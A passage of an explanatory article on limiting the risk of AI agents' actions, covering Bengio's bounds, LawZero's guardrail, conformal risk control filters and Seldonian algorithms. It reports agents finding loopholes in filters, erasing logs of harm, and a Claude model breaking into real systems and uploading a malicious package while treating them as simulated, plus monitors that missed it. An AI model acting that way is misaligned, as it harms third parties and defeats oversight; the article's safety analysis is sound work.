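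With the same δ and prior, the bound multiplies the largest product by 2,000. In the pond example it turns 0.6% into 1,200%, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

A stronger bound uses a plausibility parameter, α, between 0 and 1. The filter ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The estimate is the highest risk under any theory it keeps:

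Pr(harm | true theory) ≤ max over plausible theories of Pr(harm | theory)

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every step. For the pond, α = 0.5 keeps only the first theory and gives an estimate of 0.1%. Lowering α to 0.05 adds the second theory and raises the estimate to 5%. Lowering it to 0.01 adds the third and raises the estimate to 60%.

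A designer can use this to meet a threshold Δ for a whole run. If the filter blocks every action with an estimated risk above a cutoff C, the probability of harm over n actions is at most δ + n × C. To meet Δ = 1% over 25 actions, the designer could choose δ = 0.5% and C = 0.02%. With 1,000 theories equally likely at the start, α would then have to be below 0.000005, so a theory with a posterior of five in a million could block an action.

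These bounds require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin. Suppose the only theories with a prior above zero are that heads comes up 60% of the time and that it comes up 40% of the time. The posterior then swings between these two false theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

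### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and learns from the rewards. There were 10 arms, each with a random subset of ten possible features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, and random noise made individual rewards higher or lower. The agent started by treating each of the 1,024 possible lists as an equally likely theory.

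If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The level was about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. Pulling an arm with that average would cause an explosion half the time, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. The researchers chose this to represent cases where a goal such as profit conflicts with safety.

Each episode lasted up to 25 steps. At each step, a filter removed the arms whose estimated risk was above the cutoff C, and the agent chose among the rest. If no arms were left, the episode ended. The researchers compared four filters across 10,000 episodes, with several values of C.

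| Risk estimate used by the filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk under the true theory, which a real filter wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at low cutoffs, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average forecast | No explosions at low cutoffs, frequent ones at higher cutoffs, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Rule for independent data | Very cautious, although its assumptions were false here |
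| Rule for dependent data | Anything from very cautious to very risky, depending on α |

With α near 0, the last filter kept many theories and rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at higher cutoffs. As α rose, it rejected fewer arms, and both rewards and explosions increased. With α near 1, it relied on little more than the most probable theory and rarely rejected an arm. At C = 0.1, rewards began to fall again at high values of α because so many episodes ended early in explosions. At intermediate values of α, the filter performed much like the average forecast, sometimes better on both reward and safety and sometimes worse on both.

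The cutoff causes the many explosions at C = 0.1 under the true theory. A risk of 0.1 at every step compounds to about 0.93 over 25 steps, so that cutoff is unsafe for a whole episode even with a perfect estimator.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no filter and no explosions, and the researchers checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With large values of α, this happened more often than the theory guarantees. But the good overall result came from safer arms, and for arms with a true risk of 0.5 the estimate was usually too low. A designer who checks an estimator only on typical actions could miss this error, which matters because a reward-seeking agent prefers the dangerous arms.

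The experiment was also an easy case for the method, because the true theory was always on the list and the list was short enough to check in full. Even so, the bound guarantees nothing here when α is above 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A designer who chose α = 0.1 to get more reward could rely only on the experimental results.

### From the bounds to a working filter

Excessive caution may be hard to correct with more data. Suppose one theory is that a warehouse floor is sound except for one tile that nobody has stepped on. Any amount of data from the other tiles is consistent with this theory, and a filter that stops the robot from stepping on that tile also stops it from collecting the evidence that would refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to the agent.

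Computing the posterior is another obstacle. Outside toy problems there are too many theories to check one by one, so the proposal is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior. Finding the cautious theory is harder still, because it requires a search while the agent waits for a decision. A complete theory of the world would also be too large to handle, so the hope is to use partial explanations instead, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they do something dangerous.

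A neural network would also make mistakes, which brings back the problem of selection. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Yoshua Bengio said that an agent trained separately from the filter by reinforcement learning could learn from past rejections and find a loophole. If the agent is fully adversarial, he considers the situation "hopeless", because no filter is perfect. Bengio proposes having the filter estimate its own uncertainty and reject actions whose risk it can't estimate reliably. He also proposes training the agent and the filter together, so that the agent doesn't learn to favour actions where the filter is unreliable. An operator could also limit how many times an agent may revise and resubmit a rejected action.

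### Guarding against a set of models

A distributionally robust constraint avoids the need for a prior. The designer chooses a set of possible probability distributions and requires the threshold to hold for all of them:

max over distributions P in the set of Pr(negative outcome under P) ≤ Δ

The set might contain every distribution within some distance of the best estimate, or every distribution with a given mean and variance. The planner of Ono, Williams and Blackmore assumes normally distributed disturbances, which gives a safety margin of 2.3 standard deviations for a 1% risk and 3.1 for a 0.1% risk. If the designer knows only the mean and variance of the disturbances, the margin for a risk of Δ grows to √((1 − Δ)/Δ) standard deviations, which is about 9.9 for a 1% risk and 31.6 for a 0.1% risk.

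Bengio and colleagues' rule for dependent data also takes the worst case over a set, but their set contains only theories with enough support from the data, so it can shrink as evidence accumulates. The set in a robust constraint changes only if the designer updates it. A robust constraint's protection doesn't depend on a prior, but it doesn't cover models left out of the set, and too large a set may rule out every useful plan.

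### When the record of harm is wrong

An estimator learns about harm from records that an agent may be able to change. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether the harm data show when harm occurred or when someone or something recorded it. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can distinguish them. If the recording fails, the data match what was recorded rather than what happened, and the posterior shifts towards the second theory, perhaps dramatically.

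Suppose the agent that tidies an office's shared files could delete an important file and also erase the deletion from the log. Under the first theory, this action is certain to cause harm, and under the second it is certain not to. If the first theory's posterior probability is 0.1%, the average forecast of harm is also 0.1%, so the action passes a 1% limit. The rule for dependent data would block the action if α were 0.001 or lower, because both theories would then count as plausible.

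If α is low enough, both theories are very likely to stay on the plausible list until the recording first fails. The filter can therefore block the first tampering attempt if tampering counts as harm under the true theory. Blocking the first attempt matters most because, if an attempt succeeds, the false record becomes evidence against the true theory.

### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict events without having goals of its own. The system's first planned use is as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI's actions and blocks any action whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematical case for Scientist AI.

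The predictor would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would reward it for fitting a fixed dataset, never for the consequences of its answers. The guardrail would use the predictor's average forecast, with a safety margin for error, rather than the forecast of the most cautious plausible theory.

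Before releasing an answer, the guardrail would compare the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the release, and withhold the answer if the increase reached a cutoff. This limits the relative increase in risk, whereas Δ limits a probability. A cutoff of 0.1 would allow an answer that raises a risk from 1% to 1.1%, or from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million, although the first increase is 10,000 times as large. Koessler and colleagues preferred absolute limits for this reason.

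A separate threshold covers the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could together exceed it. They suggest dividing a risk budget among the releases but leave the method to future work.

They call a predictor dangerous if its deployment behind the guardrail would exceed this overall threshold. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

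Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be calculated directly. Finding many dangerous predictors would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

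They expect the share to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which would be a poor assumption if one blind spot, such as failing to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all the errors.

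LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. An agent that searches for high reward can still exploit the predictor's honest mistakes, so the selection problem remains. The risk is greatest in the guardrail's first planned use, where other companies will have trained the agents separately.

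The 2026 paper is theoretical. It sets requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm or report a working system. An experimental study on LawZero's list of research addresses a different question, whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The exploding bandit is still the closest thing to a test of the guardrail.

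LawZero now has more money to build one. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports C$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early version probably wouldn't meet the conditions of the proofs. Adapting an existing model would be cheaper than training one from scratch but would lose the mathematical guarantees.

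## Limiting the risk of language-model agents action by action

A language-model agent that operates software proposes one action at a time, such as tapping a button or running a command, so an operator can check each one before it takes effect. Usually, a separate model scores the action for risk, and the system executes low-risk actions, asks a person about doubtful ones and refuses the rest. Statistical methods can set the cutoff from labelled examples, without the list of theories that Bengio and colleagues' bounds require. But most of these methods limit only the average rate of harm, and only for actions that resemble the examples.

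*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can pass, hold or block each action. The filter scores the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over the run, because an agent can expose a confidential file through several steps that each look routine. Each score has a cutoff based on the scores of safe runs, which controls false alarms. If 5% of safe runs score above a cutoff, the operator knows roughly how often the filter will interrupt harmless work, but not how many harmful actions it will miss. To limit harm, the operator also needs examples of harmful actions.

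### Setting the cutoff from labelled examples

Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, works with any risk score, even one that isn't a probability. The operator collects n proposed actions and has someone label each as harmful or harmless. For a cutoff c, let H(c) be the number of harmful actions with scores at or below c, which the system would have executed. The operator picks the highest cutoff that satisfies

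(H(c) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled actions and α = 1%, H(c) can be at most 9, so the cutoff goes just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful actions.

Adding 1 counts the next action as a harmful one that the system executed. If the next action comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. A cutoff chosen with knowledge of all 1,000 labels would therefore keep the chance that the next action is both harmful and executed within 1%. The actual cutoff is at least as strict, and a stricter cutoff never makes the system execute more harmful actions, so the 1% limit holds for it too.

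The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the operator might have collected. In this calculation, there is about a 46% chance that the chosen cutoff has a true harm rate above 1%, and about a 7% chance that the rate is above 1.5%. Seldonian algorithms address that weakness by returning a policy only if it passes a test at a stated confidence level.

Strict limits also need many examples. Even if H(c) is zero, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 99 for a limit of 1% and 99,999 for a limit of 0.001%. Because α applies to a single action, an agent that proposes 20 actions per job could execute an average of 0.2 harmful actions per job under a 1% limit.

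### A filter for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to filter the actions of agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian receives the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action. It scores that particular action, because "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" can appear on the same screen. If the score is within the cutoff, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the problem and decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or stop. Both models treat text on the screen as evidence and never as instructions, so that a malicious pop-up can't replace the user's goal.

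For a limit of 5%, the method chose a cutoff of 0.952. In a test on 1,075 actions, the system executed about 90% of them, and its harm rate, the share of all actions that were both harmful and executed, was 2.42%. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would have executed 86%, with a harm rate of 0.56%. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.952 therefore let through 45 more actions, 20 of them harmful. This happened because the method selects the most permissive cutoff within the limit, regardless of how many of the extra actions are harmful. An operator can avoid this by comparing the harm rates at several cutoffs before choosing one.

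The guarantee covers the cutoff but not what happens to an action after the Guardian rejects it. In another test at the same cutoff, with the Diagnostician's decisions included, the system executed 93.3% of the actions instead of 90%, and 5.67% of all actions were both harmful and executed, which is over the limit. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, the Diagnostician released 36 that the Guardian had rejected, and 35 of those were harmful. A designer who lets a second model overrule the filter should calibrate the two together.

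Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones, separately from the training and calibration data. On the harmful tasks, adding CORA to the underlying agent raised the share of steps executed from 44.4% to 79.8%, and harmful executions from 3.58% to 4.37% of all steps. CORA asked or intervened on only 0.42% of steps in the harmless tasks. But on MobileRisk, a public test of phone agents, it raised an alarm on 54% of the safe cases.

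The benchmark figures need some caution. For GPT-5, the paper reports harmful executions as 0.40% of all steps but only 0.34% of executed steps. By the paper's own definitions, the second percentage can't be lower than the first, because executed steps are a subset of all steps.

### Harm as a share of which actions

Feng and colleagues write that an α of 1% means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Their formula limits something else, which is harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the filter rejects. The two rates are related by

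P(harmful | executed) = P(harmful and executed) / P(executed)

The difference was small in the 1,075-action test, where 26 of the 967 executed actions (2.7%) were harmful. But if a system executes only 10% of proposed actions, a 1% limit on the overall rate allows up to 10% of the executed ones to be harmful. An agent can also lower the overall rate by responding to every refusal with several more proposals that the filter refuses too. The limit then permits more harmful executions because the total number of proposals is larger.

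An overall limit is enough for an operator who knows how many actions the agent will propose and wants to predict the total harm. But a customer deciding whether to trust what the agent has done needs to know the rate of harm among executed actions.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, limit the average loss among the actions that an agent executes directly. The loss is 0 if the action succeeds, and otherwise a number up to 1 for the severity of the failure. The operator tries K cutoffs, fixed in advance, and accepts one only if

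average loss among the m executed examples + √(ln(K/δ) / (2m)) ≤ ε

Here ε is the limit and δ is the probability that the rule accepts any cutoff that breaks this limit. The guarantee therefore holds for the chosen cutoff with confidence 1 − δ, not just on average. It requires independent examples from the same source as the agent's future actions. Because actions within a run affect each other, each run can supply only one example.

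This means that strict limits require many runs. In a simulation with 40,000 runs, 20 cutoffs and δ = 10%, the square-root term was about 0.01, so the rule couldn't certify any limit below that even if no example had caused harm. The lowest limit it certified was 0.014, although the true average loss was about 0.004. With 160,000 runs, the lowest limit it certified was 0.009.

Some harmful actions must also be stopped for any such limit to hold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many outputs a system has to withhold. If a fraction μ of the outputs are wrong and at most a fraction α of the released ones may be, the system must withhold at least

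(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 5% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, limiting harmful actions to 1% of those it carries out requires refusing at least 4.04% of its proposals. Only a perfect risk score would achieve that minimum, because every harmless action refused by mistake adds to the total.

Kotte tested language models, not agents, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. A model with 72 billion parameters had a 24% error rate when extracting names, so limiting errors to 10% of released outputs required withholding at least 15.6% of all outputs. A smaller model with a 42% error rate had to withhold at least 35.6%. By measuring μ, the error rate before filtering, a designer can check whether a filter could leave the agent useful before spending money on calibration.

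### Matching the check to the action

An agent should consider the severity of an error as well as its probability when deciding which actions to check. A web search and an irreversible payment may both have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the agent can easily repeat the search. Zhang and colleagues' system therefore multiplies the estimated probability of failure by an estimated severity. It then chooses whether to execute the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) or ask a person, based on the resources each check requires and whether the action is reversible.

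They compared this with other rules in simulated runs of 20 actions. All the rules in the table had the same computing budget for checks.

| Basis for choosing checks | Runs with a serious harm | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Probability × severity | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each run | 11.82% | 4.3% |

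Most of the improvement comes from taking severity into account. CASEL's more elaborate rule allows slightly more harm than ranking actions by probability times severity, but requires human approval about 30% less often.

The risk budget's poor result may not count against whole-run limits in general, because this system deducted risk in the order that actions arrived. Once the budget was gone, it used checks on low-risk actions late in the run when those checks would have been more useful elsewhere. It also underestimated the risk of 54% of the actions it executed directly, so the harm from those actions exceeded the budget by 2%. A whole-run limit needs a way to reserve risk for the actions that most need it, as Ono, Williams and Blackmore's planner does when it divides risk between time steps.

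In their simulation, Zhang and colleagues assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors in place, a sandbox 15%, and a human approver 4%. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, the share of runs with a serious harm under CASEL tripled to 21%.

### Agents that change after calibration

A cutoff calibrated before an agent is retrained may not suit the new version, which may propose different actions and whose risk scores may mean something different. Cutoffs can also fail when moved from one dataset to another. Kotte tested 16 such transfers in cases where the error rate was above the limit, and 14 missed the target.

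*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this for a model that its operator keeps updating. Its example is a hospital whose contract says that at most 5% of the answers it releases may fail a rule-based check, at any time. Meeting the limit only on average over the long run wouldn't satisfy the contract, because an early cluster of failures would already breach it.

The method runs a betting game for each possible cutoff, starting with a stake of 1. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 5% and the bet is 0.5. Each correct answer within the cutoff multiplies the stake by 1.025, and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the stake isn't expected to grow, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the cutoff keeps the failure rate below 5%. Without any failures, this takes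 122 correct answers, and each failure cancels the gain from about 26. With 15 cutoffs to test, the required stake is higher. The system uses the most permissive cutoff that has passed and releases nothing until one does.

The resulting limit applies at every moment, with a stated probability and a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It relies on several assumptions:

- A verifier judges every answer the same way each time, and the guarantee covers only the failures it detects.
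- Answers with higher risk scores fail at least as often as those with lower ones.
- The operator updates the model only between rounds, and the safe cutoff doesn't move too far before the method restarts its bets.

Khosravi and Huo replayed 480 streams of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields, and their method stayed within the limit in all of them. It also stayed within the limit in 100 streams based on models that kept training, while releasing at least half the answers. The limits in those streams were between 15% and 40%, far above what most operators would accept for serious harm. In 16 tests with questions in a deliberately difficult order, the method always stayed within the limit, but it refused every question in nine of them.

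These questions all had checkable answers. An agent's actions are harder to check, because a verifier can mark an answer before anyone sees it, but the harm from an email may be impossible to judge until the agent sends it. If the operator could always judge the harm beforehand, they could block every harmful action.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how far a new policy may depart from an old one that is known to be safe. The agent chooses each action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

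min(π_new(a | x), β × π_old(a | x))

Suppose the old policy issues a refund in 2% of cases, the new one would issue one in 40%, and β is 5. The cap is then 10%, five times the old rate. If no other action reaches its cap, rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 raises the refund rate to about 14%. The old policy's records show how often its refunds caused harm. To estimate the new risk, the method gives each recorded refund about seven times its old weight, because refunds are now about seven times as likely. The method starts with a small β and keeps raising it as long as the estimated risk, including an allowance for the unseen next case, stays at or below α.

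The operator has to know the probability of every action under both policies, and the situations must stay much the same. The guarantee again holds on average, with an extra term that grows with how much replacing one record could change β. The old records contain no evidence about actions the old policy never took, so the cap for those actions is zero.

In tests on selecting training data for three prediction problems, the method kept the rate of rule violations at the chosen limit of 20%. In simulated protein design, more than 80% of proposals became unusable without a limit. Limits somewhat above 60% gave better designs than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. None of the experiments involved an agent using software tools, but an operator who upgrades a well-tested agent could use the same approach.

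### Asking the model for its own estimate

The simplest risk estimator would be the agent itself, since it already has the context. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise risks and act on them in 328 dangerous situations, using another language model to simulate the tools. Given a short description of the situation, such as an agent deleting files without checking their importance, every model recognised the risk in more than 98% of cases. Given the full record of the run, they recognised it in 60% to 88%. When they had to continue the run themselves, they acted safely in only 5% to 26%.

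The first two figures overstate how well the models recognise risk, because every case was dangerous and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The last figure probably makes agents look less safe than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tests from runs in which agents had already done something risky. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Even so, the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was large, and it did not shrink in the more capable models tested.

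The gap also suggests a remedy, because a model can be a useful judge of an action that it would itself have taken. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model criticise each proposed action, after a summary had removed distracting detail. With GPT-4o, the share of safe actions rose from 9.1% to 72.3%, compared with 53.6% when they only added safety instructions to the agent's prompt.

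Another approach is to state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target, with a penalty for wrong answers that makes answering worthwhile only above that target. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule of this kind. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and declining scores 0. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected score for answering is p − 0.85, so the model should answer only when p is above 0.85. The rule doesn't provide p, so the model has to estimate it.

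Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether 12 versions of four small open models follow such a rule. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined to answer 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt gave the models the probability that their answer was correct.

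Larger models do better. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B uses its confidence when deciding whether to answer but gives it too little weight, so its confidence has to be about 15 points higher to offset a ten-point rise in the stated threshold. Moon reports that four leading models in an earlier study declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

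It is safer to compare the estimated probability with the threshold in ordinary software outside the model, because the model then can't disregard the threshold, although the estimate may still be wrong. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its answer was correct, adjusting the resulting probability using labelled questions, and releasing the answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can never release more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it clearly beat leaving the decision to the model. But when Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another, it did worse than the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.75.

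### When the agent thinks nothing is real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

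A mistake of this kind can defeat any threshold on estimated risk:

P(real harm) = P(the surroundings are real) × P(harm | the surroundings are real)

If an agent puts the first probability at 0.5%, an action that would certainly cause harm in the real world has an estimated risk of 0.5% and passes a 1% limit. The same error lowers the estimate for every action in the run, so checking each one separately doesn't help.

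Anthropic found that the model's reading of the evidence was biased. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs one at a time, without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to give clearer signs that the system was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A better risk estimate inside the agent would therefore not have been enough.

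An outside filter helps only if it judges actions independently of the agent. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks the reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three incidents tested, and Anthropic's new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. A designer can reduce the problem by hiding the agent's reasoning from the filter and having the filter treat every system as real unless the operator has confirmed otherwise.

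### Intent and approval

Many of an agent's harmful actions break no rule but aren't what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody can properly calibrate a score for whether an action matches what the user wanted. Software can check afterwards whether a payment stayed within budget, but no record shows what the user meant. Operators rely instead on complaints and corrections, which measure what users will tolerate rather than what they wanted. Users may also approve of an action they never intended if the outcome happens to be good.

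Bhatia and Neuman would report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an estimate for intent with its uncertainty stated. They would also require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. Another option is to replace intent with something observable, such as "the user cancels the order within a day". Conformal risk control then works as usual, but the meaning of α depends on the chosen label. For example, Feng and colleagues instructed their benchmark's automatic judge to count an action as harmless when the evidence was insufficient, so their harm rates don't count doubtful cases as harmful.

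Sending doubtful actions to a person for approval creates a second difficulty, because frequent requests, Bhatia and Neuman warn, train users to "rubber-stamp" them. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 50 are harmful. The filter lets through 10 of the harmful actions and holds the other 40 among 100 requests for approval. If the user rejects all 40, 1% of the proposed actions are harmful and get executed. If the user approves half of the 40 out of habit, the rate is 3%. A stricter filter can make this worse, because the requests it adds are mostly harmless and strengthen the user's habit of approving.

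Refusing outright isn't always safe either. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's software then requires the user's full bank history. The security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided to hand over the documents. The designer should therefore include losses from stopping halfway among the possible harms, and have the agent check what later steps will require before it makes a payment it can't recover.

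To keep approvals meaningful, an operator can reserve them for irreversible actions and use sandboxes or automatic checks for the rest. The operator can also measure how well users catch harmful requests by adding a few test ones that do nothing if approved. If users approve a quarter of these, the operator should assume that a quarter of the harmful actions held for approval will go ahead, and count them in the harm rate when setting the cutoff.

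## Showing from data that the threshold is met

A designer who has built a risk limit into an agent still has to show that the agent keeps to it. The evidence is usually a set of test runs, and a lucky set can make a dangerous policy look safe. Any claim based on test runs therefore involves both the risk threshold Δ and δ, the highest probability the designer accepts of approving a policy whose risk is above Δ. The confidence level is 1 − δ.

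Suppose an office sets Δ at 0.1% per job for its file-tidying agent and δ at 5%. The limit then allows the agent to lose a file in up to one job out of 1,000, and an agent that exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. More test runs can lower δ without changing the agent, but meeting a lower Δ may require a safer agent. A manager who confuses the two might read "δ = 0.1%" as an accident rate and accept an agent that fails in one job out of ten, because Δ was 10%.

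### What the guarantee is about

In the frequentist reading, a probability describes how often a random event happens over many repetitions. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that the two numbers therefore can't be meaningfully combined into a 95% probability that this policy is safe. The policy has a fixed risk, even if nobody knows what it is. That risk is either within Δ or above it, so the probability that the policy is safe can only be 0 or 1. A Bayesian can assign a degree of belief to the policy being safe, as Bengio and colleagues do with theories of the world, but that requires a prior.

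Thomas and colleagues also reject a rule that lets a learner choose any policy that looks safe at confidence 1 − δ. Suppose the learner considers 1,000 policies, all slightly over the limit, and has a 5% chance of judging each one safe. On average it will judge 50 of them safe, and it can then pick whichever earns the most reward. In general, the probability of choosing an unsafe policy can be as high as δ times the number of policies, up to 1.

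The data do vary at random, and so does the policy that an algorithm produces from them. Thomas and colleagues therefore place the requirement on the algorithm:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are unacceptable. For a risk threshold, g is the policy's probability of the negative outcome minus the limit Δ. If many designers ran the algorithm on separate data sets, at most a fraction δ of them would receive a policy that exceeds the limit. Conformal risk control, by contrast, limits only the average risk across those designers.

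### A Seldonian algorithm step by step

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets this requirement Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one works as follows:

1. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and chooses δ. The user may only need to label past runs as harmful or harmless, without knowing which policies cause harm.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
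3. Using the first part, it searches for a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
4. Using the second part, it calculates an upper bound on g for that candidate, at confidence 1 − δ.
5. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Splitting the data prevents the search from fitting the candidate policy to the test data. The algorithm can compare thousands of policies on the first part because it tests only one of them on the second.

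"No solution found" can mean that there is too little data or that the user asked for something impossible. This answer is useful when an existing policy can stay in place, such as a bank's old lending rules. An agent that can't avoid acting, such as a descending spacecraft, needs a fallback prepared in advance.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how the algorithm calculates the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution of losses between 0 and 1, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)) for m test runs, the same kind of margin as in Zhang and colleagues' rule for cutoffs. With no failures, Δ = 1% and δ = 5%, it requires 14,979 test runs, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes requires 299. Student's t-test usually needs less data than Hoeffding's inequality, but it assumes that the average loss roughly follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues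 call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

The t-test can be badly wrong when failures are rare. If ten test runs contain no failure, their standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound is also zero and the algorithm would approve the policy. Designers should use the exact calculation when the negative outcome is a yes-or-no event.

### Student grades and insulin doses

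*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) reports the main experiments. The first predicted university grades, using the entrance exam scores and later grades of 43,303 students in Brazil. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, an introduction for general readers. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm, with the gap limited to 0.05 points and δ = 5%, stayed within the limit and always found a solution.

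The researchers then predicted whether each student's average would be above 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and 250 trials. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five definitions. Two existing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one.

The insulin experiment is closer to the problem a decision-making agent faces. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, using a calculator to work out the dose. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause confusion, coma or death. In a detailed simulation of human metabolism, the algorithm received daily records from an existing calculator and searched for a better one. It could return a new calculator only if the records showed with enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common.

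Thomas and colleagues compared the Seldonian algorithm with a similar algorithm that had no such constraint, although its reward penalised low blood sugar. Across 200 trials, the comparison algorithm often returned a calculator that made low blood sugar more common, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. The penalty wasn't enough because the comparison algorithm chose whichever calculator had the best estimated reward, even when the estimate came from too little data. The Seldonian algorithm found improvements using one to five months of data.

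With no failures in 200 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the Seldonian algorithm fails in fewer than 1.5% of such trials. The result applies to simulated patients, and the researchers say that neither algorithm is ready for direct clinical use. The constraint was also relative to the old calculator, so a new one could be just as dangerous. To apply an absolute threshold, the user could label each day by whether blood sugar fell dangerously low and require the probability of such a day to be below, say, 1%.

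### A safety test for language models

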